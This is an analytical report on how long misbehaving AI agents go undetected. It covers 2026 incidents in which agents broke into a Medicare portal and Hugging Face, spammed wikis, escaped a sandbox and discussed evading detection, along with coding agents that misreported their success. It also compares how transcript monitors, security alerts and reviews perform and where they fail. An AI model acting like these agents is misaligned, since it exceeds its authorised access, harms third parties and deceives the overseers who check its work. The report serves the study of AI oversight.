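On 18 June, an OpenAI research model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records.

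OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face break-in. That gives a detection latency of about eight weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, didn't find out until 11 September. OpenAI had emailed one of the agency's public inboxes on 10 September, and staff checked that inbox once a day.

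The agency's dwell time was therefore 85 days, and OpenAI had known about the incident for nearly four weeks of that time. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic had contacted its victims three days after identifying them. An operator's detection latency can therefore be weeks shorter than a victim's dwell time in the same incident.

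The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, discovered agent activity on its sites when it investigated them after hearing about other cases. It disclosed the activity on 5 October and said it believes OpenAI operated the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the agents made unapproved edits, almost all of them tests on pages that general readers do not see. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to fetch data from other websites by misusing a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, but failed.

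Wikimedia may have noticed the agents' effects much earlier. The agents sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, and the foundation says their traffic may have contributed to an outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) links to Wikimedia's record of the 13 May outage, during which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. If agents did help to cause it, Wikimedia noticed the damage immediately but publicly linked it to them only 145 days later. The connection is uncertain, and websites have many other sources of heavy automated traffic.

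### The cases compared

The table includes the Hugging Face break-in for comparison. All dates are from 2026.

| Case | Start | First signal | Operator's recognition | Detection channel | Disclosure | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, earliest incident | April | Not published | 24 July | Retrospective review | 30 July | 12–16 weeks |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July or slightly earlier | 28 July | Network alert | After 28 July | 2–3.5 days |
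| OpenAI, German wiki | 11 May or earlier | 2 June | Not published | Not published for OpenAI; outside researchers for the public | 4 September | Not published; perhaps 6–14 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Not published | Mid-August | Retrospective review | 24 September | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI, Wikimedia | Not published | Possibly 13 May | Not published | Victim's own investigation | 5 October | Not published |
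| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 26 May, before the break-in | 20 July | Security alert, then evidence from the victim | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days |

We know at least roughly how long five of these cases took to come to light. Their median is about six to eight weeks, depending on when OpenAI learned of the wiki, which is several times Mandiant's median of 14 days for human intruders. The comparison is weak, partly because it rests on only five cases.

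The biggest problem is that the discoveries were connected. Anthropic's review, OpenAI's review, the researchers' search and Wikimedia's investigation all followed the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's agent had misbehaved about three months before people started looking, and the Medicare agent about one month before. How long these incidents went unnoticed therefore depends heavily on the date of an unrelated incident. If the break-in had happened in October instead of July, Anthropic's earliest incident might have gone unnoticed for half a year, and without the break-in some of these incidents might still be unknown.

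The two shortest latencies, at AISI and Hugging Face, came from cases where a security alert caught agents that were still running. This doesn't prove that alerts are generally faster than reviews. A review can find only what earlier alerts missed, so its cases tend to be old, like the human intrusions that outsiders report. Right truncation, however, makes latencies look shorter, because agents that are still hidden cannot be in the table.

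The operators were also unusual in that they all develop or test advanced AI, so they stored transcripts and had skilled people who could search them. An ordinary company whose agents answer customers' emails may keep fewer records and have nobody looking for this kind of problem. Its incidents could take longer to find, although its agents would also be asked to break into systems less often.

The table also depends partly on what operators chose to publish. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune. OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it released on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Future reports would help forecasters most if they included the dates when the first unauthorised act occurred and when somebody understood it.

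### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, which also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has a larger collection of cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
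| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use, and it left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scored each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much the agent did to avoid detection. Higher tiers are for behaviour that would take stronger oversight to catch or stop.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent went beyond its task and used some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if operators used it.

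Several cases support METR's view that missing evidence has not been the main cause of delay so far. Anthropic had the transcripts of its three incidents for weeks or months, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described their actions openly in text that no monitor was checking. In AISI's test, the agent altered its public posts, but AISI could still reconstruct its actions from the run records.

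However, the finding partly reflects how METR collected its cases, since an agent that had successfully erased its traces would probably not have ended up in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Even if the 44 were a random sample of all incidents, finding no successful erasure among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

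The sample is not random. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the most interesting incidents after a quick review. Nearly half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its agents misbehave.

The finding also does not show how quickly monitoring would detect incidents. An operator that checks transcripts once a quarter could catch every incident in the catalogue and still take up to three months to notice each one.

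### Quiet failures in ordinary use

The incidents at AI developers involve hacking, secret message boards and stolen passwords. In everyday use, agents more often go wrong in less dramatic ways, and there is some evidence about how long those failures last.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant system that he built and runs. It performs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as compiling a news digest, and sends him the results by chat message. He analysed 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. He included only incidents that affected the live system, went through a period when every automated indicator looked normal, and had a completed investigation of their causes.

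These failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

Human readers can catch failures that automated tests miss. In one case, a bug saved an error page where the system kept its source material. The language model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Every automated test passed because the job had run and produced fluent text, but somebody who follows the industry could tell that the story was false.

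In another case, a component could not find a file, so it ran without its usual filter. It logged the change, but nobody read the entry and the fault lasted five days. Some checks also failed. One fault stopped a monitoring script for seven days, and Wu found that 67 checks had been doing nothing for months. He now deliberately breaks parts of the system to confirm that each check raises an alarm, much as a red team stages an intrusion to test security staff.

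People found 70% of the failures that automated checks had not caught immediately, since Wu's criteria exclude the rest. This does not mean that people are better than automated checks at finding failures. If the checks had immediately caught another 178 failures in the same period, people would have found about 15 of 200, or less than 8%.

It also comes from one system with one attentive user, who designed the software and knew what its output should look like. A company whose staff skim an agent's reports, or never see them, would probably discover such failures later. The system had been running for only about three months, so the study could not include failures that stayed hidden longer. Wu classified the incidents together with an AI assistant, without independent reviewers.

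Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that his configuration checks had prevented none of them, but that the checks he added afterwards would stop 87% from recurring. The volunteers who found 12 more websites within days of the wiki report also had an earlier case to guide them. A new kind of failure may take weeks to discover, but later examples can come to light much faster because people know what to look for.

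Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, covers a wider range of systems. She assembled 50 incidents, of which 36 were verifiable public cases from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. The other 14 were composites that she constructed. She sorted them by how they became visible:

- *Immediate*: an alert goes off within minutes.
- *Delayed*: somebody discovers the failure within hours or days.
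- *Silent*: the failure comes to light only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later.

Nineteen of the 36 public cases (53%) were silent, which is a rough sign that long delays are common among failures that become public. The figure doesn't measure how often AI failures go unnoticed, because a failure that software catches in two minutes rarely ends up in court.

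Her categories also combine the delay with the detection channel, which a forecast needs to separate. For example, a failure that a user complains about after an hour has no clear category. One of her six types of failure, a broken system for measuring quality, counts as silent by definition, so a collection with more of these cases will have a higher silent share.

Many of the failures she discusses do not involve agents. In one, a lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. She also discusses the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which began operating in 1999 and contributed to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Horizon lasted years because the organisation treated the software's figures as the truth. The same could happen with an agent,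 but Horizon is weak evidence of how long an agent's unauthorised act would last.

### Faults are not the same as misbehaviour

A *fault* is a failure to do an authorised job properly, whereas misbehaviour is doing something unauthorised. Wu's system had a fault, because it was supposed to write a digest and wrote a bad one. OpenAI's agents may have answered some of their research questions very well, but they misbehaved by filling a German wiki with messages, which nobody had authorised. An event can be both, as when a coding agent misreads an instruction and deletes a folder without permission.

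A fault usually spoils the output, so the person who receives the output may notice. Misbehaviour may leave the output intact or even improve it, so Wu's 70% probably overestimates how much misbehaviour users would discover.

However, an unauthorised act often affects somebody else's system, which has its own logs and defences. A false news digest would not have triggered the network alert at AISI or the automatic removal at PyPI. Among the agent incidents where we know how the operator found out, it was never because a user had read the agent's finished work and thought it looked odd.

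Wu's data on how long failures lasted is more useful than his data on how they were detected. It shows that a system with thousands of automated checks, and an owner who read its output, could fail for up to two months before anyone noticed, even though no agent was trying to hide. He recommends that every report of an agent incident state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Only some of the reports on the 2026 agent incidents give both.

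## How quickly can automated monitors catch an agent?

An automated monitor can judge one of an agent's actions in about ten seconds, but catching the agent can take far longer. The monitor may not run until the agent has finished, and its alert may then wait behind hundreds of false ones.

### From transcript to response

Software first saves a transcript of the agent's run. A monitor then reads it and scores how suspicious it looks, for instance on the 1 to 10 severity scale in Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the system alerts a person, who decides whether the agent is misbehaving and what to do.

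According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies monitor their internal agents *offline*, meaning that the monitor reviews actions the agent has already taken. Monitors can also check actions as they happen. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, allows or blocks each action that its coding agent, Claude Code, is about to take.

The total delay is the sum of the delays at each step. Suppose that at 10:00 an agent starts copying files it should not have. The table uses invented times to compare a monitor that runs continuously with an identical one that runs every midnight.

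| Step | Continuous monitor | Midnight monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Software saves the record | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Record waits for the monitor | None | 14 hours |
| Monitor scores the record | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Alert waits for a reviewer | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Reviewer works out what happened | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **Detection latency** | **About 2 hours 20 minutes** | **About 23 hours 20 minutes** |
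| Reviewer stops the agent | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Making a ten-second monitor ten times as fast would save nine seconds, while running it more often or having reviewers on duty at night would save hours. Scoring only finished runs also delays detection on long tasks. If an agent misbehaves in the second hour of a 20-hour run, the monitor won't check its transcript for at least another 18 hours.

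Coverage limits how many bad runs monitoring can catch. If a monitor reads 60% of runs, flags 90% of the bad ones it reads, and reviewers correctly judge 80% of those alerts, the operator catches 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43% of the bad runs. Even a perfect monitor with perfect reviewers would catch only 60%. Because 43% is less than half, the median detection latency would depend on how quickly some other channel found the rest, however fast the monitor was.

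Full monitoring can be expensive. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* recommends monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and notes that network security teams long ago began sampling traffic, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. But sampling would probably have missed incidents as rare as Anthropic's three.

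Developers can monitor all activity with less computing by running a quick check on everything and a slower, better one only on whatever looks doubtful. Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1%, according to Tech Policy Press. The method misses anything the quick check wrongly clears, because the better check never runs on it.

### Does the alarm go off at the right moment?

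Most tests of monitors report whether a monitor flagged a bad run, but not when. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) also measured the timing. They used language models to write thousands of coding-agent runs based on 127 incident patterns. In each rogue run, the agent works normally until a known step *r*, when it does something harmful, such as sending passwords to an outside server. The detector reads each step before the agent carries it out, and first flags the run at step *d*.

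The study defines three measures:

- *Early Intervention Rate*: among the rogue runs that the detector flags, the share it flags at the harmful step or within the next three, so that *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3.
- *Intervention Gap*: the average of *d* − *r* over the flagged rogue runs. A negative gap means that the detector tends to fire before the agent has done anything wrong.
- *Tokens Saved*: the share of the agent's text from step *r* onwards that the flag came in time to stop. It leaves out runs that the detector flagged before step *r*.

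Suppose an agent turns rogue at step 6 of a 12-step run in which all steps are equally long. A flag at step 7 has a gap of 1 and counts as early. Stopping the run there prevents six of the seven harmful steps, or 86%. A flag at step 11 has a gap of 5, which is too late to count as early, and prevents only 29%. A flag at step 2 has a gap of −4 and gets no credit, because the agent hadn't turned rogue yet. The three gaps average less than one step, although only one flag came at a useful time, so the average gap can be misleading on its own.

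Felicia and colleagues tried four detectors on 108 rogue runs and 108 matching clean ones:

| Detector | Method | Rogue runs flagged | Early Intervention Rate | Intervention Gap | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | A language model judges each step in context | 95% | 89% | −0.4 steps | 6% |
| HybridGuard | Text patterns first, then the model if they are unsure | 76% | 40% | −2.7 | 44% |
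| StaticGuard | 847 text patterns | 86% | 23% | −5.0 | 78% |
| ConstraintGuard | 23 categories of forbidden behaviour | 24% | 8% | −5.3 | 25% |

StaticGuard flagged most of the rogue runs, but its timing was no better than chance. Flagging every run at a random step would have given an early rate of 24%. Its patterns match code that also appears in ordinary work, so it usually fired about five steps before the agent did anything wrong. A reviewer who looked into such an alert would find nothing wrong yet and might close the alert. LLMJudge caught about 85% of rogue runs in time and StaticGuard about 20%, calculated by multiplying the share of rogue runs each detector flagged by its early rate.

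HybridGuard is a two-stage system that saves money by sending a step to a model only when pattern matching can't classify it confidently. The model was therefore never run on the other steps, and HybridGuard flagged fewer rogue runs than either pattern matching or the model did alone. Switching to a bigger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the early rate from 89% to 93%, but it cost 50 times as much and flagged slightly fewer rogue runs.

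Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. That is a lot to infer from two sets of rules, and the AISI incident is a counterexample, since a conventional security alert about Tor traffic exposed the agent. Rules can work well for actions the operator knows should never happen, but they are much worse at detecting when an ordinary-looking command isn't part of the job.

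Even LLMJudge was weaker on some kinds of harm. Its early rate was 100% for destructive actions but 78% for data theft and 72% for *privilege escalation*, in which an agent gives itself more access than it should have. These figures are rough because there were only about 18 runs of each kind, but the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were after both data and extra access.

The runs in the wider dataset average fewer than 13 steps and are tidier than real logs. Real agents can work for much longer, and one sequence in the AISI test lasted 34 hours. In a run that long, a monitor would have to recognise a harmful step among far more harmless ones. The study also counts steps, not minutes, and three steps may take a few seconds or several hours.

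### Seconds to check a step

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) timed the automatic part of the process in seconds. Their system has rules in plain language, each linked to a tool. When an agent uses that tool, the system checks, for example, whether the agent has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent follows instructions to limit and repair the damage, then writes a new rule to block similar actions in future.

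| Agent | Check | Containment and repair | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Handles objects in a simulated environment | 9 seconds | 22 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 12 seconds | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |

An incident could therefore be over within 17 to 38 seconds of the check starting. The system detected about 96% of the coding agent's incidents, all 143 incidents in the simulated environment, and 44 of 47 in the browser. It did not wrongly flag any of the 85 safe tasks.

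These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test. When a language model wrote the rules, the detection rate for the coding agent fell to 85%. A new kind of misbehaviour might not match any rule. Where the researchers measured the delay, the checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer, which might tempt an operator to switch them off.

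The check also comes after the action, too late to save a deleted file. And because the agent is judging its own action, a mistaken belief may affect both the action and the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 thought the real company it was attacking was part of an exercise, so it might well have answered that nothing was wrong. A separate monitor would at least not start from the agent's own plan.

These steps are short partly because no person is involved in them. Xiao and colleagues say their times are not directly comparable with dwell time because they measure single steps rather than whole incidents. An operator can avoid waiting for a reviewer by letting software stop an agent automatically, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

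### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an operator has one million agent runs a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and only 0.1% of the good ones:

- 90% of 10 bad runs gives 9 true alerts.
- 0.1% of 999,990 good runs gives about 1,000 false alerts.

So 9 of about 1,009 alerts are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the operator needs 168 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

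False alarms delay review when there are too few reviewers. If the staff can handle 500 alerts a day and take them in the order they arrive, the queue grows by about 509 a day. After ten days, a new alert waits about ten days for a reviewer, even though the monitor raised it within seconds.

A less sensitive monitor may then catch more bad runs. If the operator raises the threshold so that the monitor flags only 70% of the bad runs but just 0.01% of the good ones, it will produce 7 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and the staff can review all of them the same day. Reviewing 500 random alerts at the old threshold would have found, on average, between four and five of the ten bad runs.

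The published monitors are far from a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. LLMJudge flagged 5.6% of clean runs. In the study's larger test collection, 8.1% of runs were rogue, and at that rate about 60% of LLMJudge's alerts would be real. If only 10 in a million daily runs were rogue, it would raise about 56,000 false alerts a day, nearly 6,000 for every real one. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that is too few to show whether it meets the 0.1% rate, because its true rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

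The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs were bad, roughly four times the rate in the example. Across all the runs, the same monitor would have raised about 146 alerts, a manageable number to review, and five or six of them would have been real.

Milder misbehaviour is far more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. If 2% of a million runs were bad, the monitor in the example would raise nearly 19,000 alerts a day, and about 95% would be real. Reviewers would then mainly have to decide which alerts mattered.

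Large incidents are also easier to detect than the example suggests, because a single alert can expose many agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had only a 1% independent chance of flagging each agent, it would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a monitor that misreads one agent's behaviour will probably misread the same behaviour in others. Even so, a lone agent that misbehaves once is clearly harder to detect.

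### Can AI investigators follow up the alerts?

An operator that cannot hire enough reviewers may hand alerts to other AI agents. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such agents investigate. The researchers simulated companies with hundreds of thousands of recorded events, such as logins, emails and file transfers, and hid 74 kinds of attack among them. They also added innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad while travelling. Each agent received a short alert and could call a language model up to 20 times before writing its report.

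The study scores both the investigation and the report:

- *Event recall* is the share of the attacker's actions that the investigator came across while searching.
- *Findings recall* is the share of the expected conclusions that appear in the report.
- *Indicator recall* is the share of the attack's technical traces, such as internet and email addresses, that the report lists.
- *Indicator precision* is the share of the traces listed in the report that really belong to the attack.

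If an attack left 10 traces and a report lists 12, of which 8 are correct, the report's indicator recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Low recall means the investigator missed part of the attack, and low precision means it flagged harmless activity as part of the attack.

The averages below are for five investigator designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a simulated healthcare company with more than 300 employees.

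| Length of attack | Event recall | Findings recall | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 97% | 100% | 76% | 56% |
| Hours | 97% | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Days | 82% | 86% | 89% | 60% |

The investigators found most of what happened, but between 30% and 44% of the traces they listed were innocent. A person would still have to check their reports before taking action such as blocking an address or cancelling an account. The researchers tried tripling the amount of suspicious-looking innocent activity with one design, and it made little difference.

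Slow attacks without an obvious anomaly were much harder. In one scenario, an attacker diverts invoice payments through plausible emails spread over weeks. Event recall was between 37% and 76%, depending on the investigator and the company. The investigators tended to find the first suspicious event but miss what followed. They also struggled with employees who stole data using valid accounts. Event recall was between 50% and 66% for staff who download many files before resigning.

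An agent that misuses access it already has would look much like those employees, although its operator would also have its transcript. Every investigation in Amouyal and colleagues' test began with an alert about the right incident, so the scores don't measure how long a slow, quiet intrusion lasts before it triggers an alert. The comparison with human investigators is also unfinished, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

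### What OpenAI and Anthropic run now

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models.

OpenAI's monitors check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get round security. The company has extended them since the Hugging Face break-in and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

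OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something concerning. This target excludes any time the agent had been misbehaving before the system detected it. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If staff meet both targets, a serious alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The rule for doubtful cases may matter more than the speed. In June, responders investigated an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue.

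OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because hundreds of agents were involved and many described their plans openly. But OpenAI extended the monitoring after studying this incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Designers can make a monitor sensitive enough to catch any past incident, and only the number of harmless runs it flags would show whether it is too sensitive.

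Paging staff might not have prevented the break-in either. The agents reached the internet about three days before they first took confidential data from Hugging Face, so a page "more than a day" before the theft could still have come two days after their escape. Staff would also have had to take the page more seriously than they took the port-sweep alert in June.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about *auto-review*, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on a set of runs from the break-in, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This claim also relies on hindsight, as do the statements by AISI and Anthropic that live monitoring would have exposed their incidents sooner. The timings in *AIR* and the scores in *StepShield* come from planned experiments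 rather than hindsight, but the incidents were artificial.

GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. The developers know which transcripts are harmful, so they can measure how many the monitor catches, but that catch rate applies to real incidents only if real misbehaviour looks similar. A capable agent may also try to avoid being flagged.

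Much of this monitoring depends on agents putting their reasoning into words. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors that read an agent's reasoning are more effective than those that see only its actions, but warned that this advantage may be fragile. There are signs that it is shrinking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

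Anthropic has begun to use monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make these numbers readable. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a short description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, which pushes the descriptions to carry real information. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output did not say so.

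Such a monitor could in principle raise an alert before an agent has written or done anything suspicious. However, the training does not directly reward accuracy, so a fluent description may be wrong. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Outsiders have had little way to check how well these systems work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well a company oversees its agents' actions, and says Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. Monika_j and Hobbhahn want such evaluators to test a developer's specific claims about its monitors, starting with whether those monitors cover every internal use of its agents. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works,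 has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

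## Which channel is likely to catch a misbehaving agent first?

If an operator runs a live monitor over everything its agents do, that monitor will probably catch a misbehaving agent first. Operators mostly lacked such a monitor on the runs behind the 2026 incidents, so they relied on ordinary security alerts or later searches of stored transcripts. Outsiders sometimes saw the effects days or weeks before the operator understood them, but did not know whose agents had caused them.

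### Seven channels compared

| Channel | What it can see | Usual delay | What it misses | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | Reasoning and tool calls in the runs it covers | Seconds to a day, plus the wait for a reviewer | Runs it doesn't cover; harm that reads like ordinary work | None among the main 2026 incidents |
| Security alert | Logins, network traffic, running programs | Minutes to days | Misuse of access the agent already has | Tor traffic in AISI's test |
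| Outage or unusual cost | Heavy use of a service | Hours to days | Anything small | Artifactory's failure on 4 July |
| Users and staff | Results that look wrong, or odd behaviour they come across | Minutes to months | Work that nobody reads | Most of the quiet failures in Wu's assistant |
| Outside victim or platform | Effects on its own systems | An hour to months | Whose agent it is | Hugging Face's discovery of the break-in |
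| Retrospective review | Whatever the stored records contain | Until somebody decides to look | Anything the operator didn't record or keep | Anthropic's three incidents |
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent recognises as unauthorised | None, if it reports at all | Acts it believes are allowed or doesn't disclose | None among the main 2026 incidents |

A slower channel can catch more incidents than the fastest one. Suppose an operator has 100 incidents. Security alerts catch 25 within a day, and users notice another 15 within a month. A quarterly review then finds 40 of the remaining 60, as many as the other two channels combined.

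The lack of an example for transcript monitors is only weak evidence against them, because when a monitor stops an agent within a minute, the case seldom becomes a public incident.

A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Security alerts go to people whose job is to respond, but they may explain an alert away, as OpenAI's responders did with the port sweep in June. An outage gets immediate attention, but mostly from people who want the service back. Staff who notice something odd may not know whom to tell, or may not think it worth reporting. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

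Retrospective reviews are likely to lead to action, because people who search old transcripts for incidents have already decided that incidents matter, but months can pass before anyone starts a review.

### Loud side effects and quiet errors

An agent that overloads a server attracts attention early because somebody already checks whether the server works, and that person doesn't need to know what the agent was supposed to do. The moderator of the German wiki seems to have noticed a spike in traffic, according to CPO Magazine. But to find a subtle error, someone has to know the right answer, which can mean redoing the work.

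Small effects also take longer to separate from ordinary variation. Suppose a company scores the quality of an agent's work every day, and the score normally varies with a standard deviation of *s* points. Averaging the scores over *n* days reduces that variation to *s*/√*n*. If staff investigate once the average is two of these reduced standard deviations below normal, a lasting drop of *d* points takes roughly this many days to show:

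*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

With *s* = 5, a drop of 20 points shows on the first day, a drop of 5 points after about four days, and a drop of 1 point after about 100. Halving the drop quadruples the wait. The formula assumes that the company knows the normal score and that one day's variation doesn't affect the next day's. Many companies don't score their agents' work at all.

Costs follow a similar pattern. An agent that doubles its own spending adds 100% to the bill of an operator with one agent, but only 0.01% to the bill of an operator with 10,000 similar agents. A large operator would have to track each agent's spending to notice the increase.

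Conspicuous effects show that something is wrong but don't necessarily show why, so they speed up the first signal more than the recognition that an agent is responsible. Wikimedia knew about its May outage at once but took months to link it tentatively to agents.

### Will an agent report itself?

Attackers revealed 14% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, mostly because they wanted money. An agent that is trying to finish a task usually has no reason to contact the victim, so victims can't count on a message like a ransom note to alert them.

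The closest that agents came to announcing themselves in 2026 was a set of usernames. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the accounts agents used on the German wiki had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name, and the moderator still took the posts for spam. The agents weren't trying to get caught, either. They made backups when the moderator deleted pages, and some of their messages discussed how to avoid detection.

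An agent could tell its operator what it had done, which would be a better warning than a ransom note. The agent would have to recognise the act as unauthorised and report it, and a person would have to read the report. If an agent recognised 60% of its unauthorised acts and reported half of those, and staff read 80% of the reports, the operator would learn of 24% of the acts this way.

Anthropic's incidents show how an agent can fail to recognize that an attack is real, and so have nothing to report. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it considered that doing so might be a real attack. According to Lowenstein Sandler, it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the 2026 date looked staged.

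It is also not enough for an agent to recognise that something is wrong. The research model that broke into a company's application correctly concluded that its target was real and stopped, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its July review. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that recognised the attack as outside their task still joined in.

Agents can send such a message. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how, in April, a researcher dared an early Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer and report back. The model did both and also found a way onto the open internet. But the researcher had asked for the message, so the test is no evidence that an agent would report its own misbehavior without being asked.

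An operator could easily ask every agent at the end of a run whether it did anything outside its instructions, and could also give it a way to alert a person during the run. An admission would be worth investigating, but a denial would be weak evidence of good behaviour. Penalising admissions in training might teach agents to stop making them.

### What an outside victim would have to do

A victim can warn an operator only if it notices the activity, realises that an agent is responsible, works out who runs the agent, reaches that organisation and persuades it to look. If each step independently had a 70% chance of success, victims would successfully warn the operator in only 17% of incidents.

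Victims sometimes notice an intrusion themselves. Hugging Face found and stopped the one on its systems before OpenAI made contact, so Lowenstein Sandler is wrong to include it with the Anthropic incident as a case where the affected companies failed to identify the activity themselves. But Rob Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, says that the agents' first probes of Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for escalation.

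A post-mortem of the attack, co-written by Lee and reviewed by Hugging Face's team, recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake systems that no legitimate user has reason to touch. A single use of a decoy is a much stronger signal than a series of slightly odd logins, and Lee says agents cannot easily tell decoys from the real thing. Decoys would help a victim notice an agent, but not identify who runs it.

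People recognise an agent more easily when they are looking for one. The researchers who found the wiki posts in August inferred that agents had written them because the edits came at superhuman speed and focused narrowly on technical questions that resembled the tests AI companies use.

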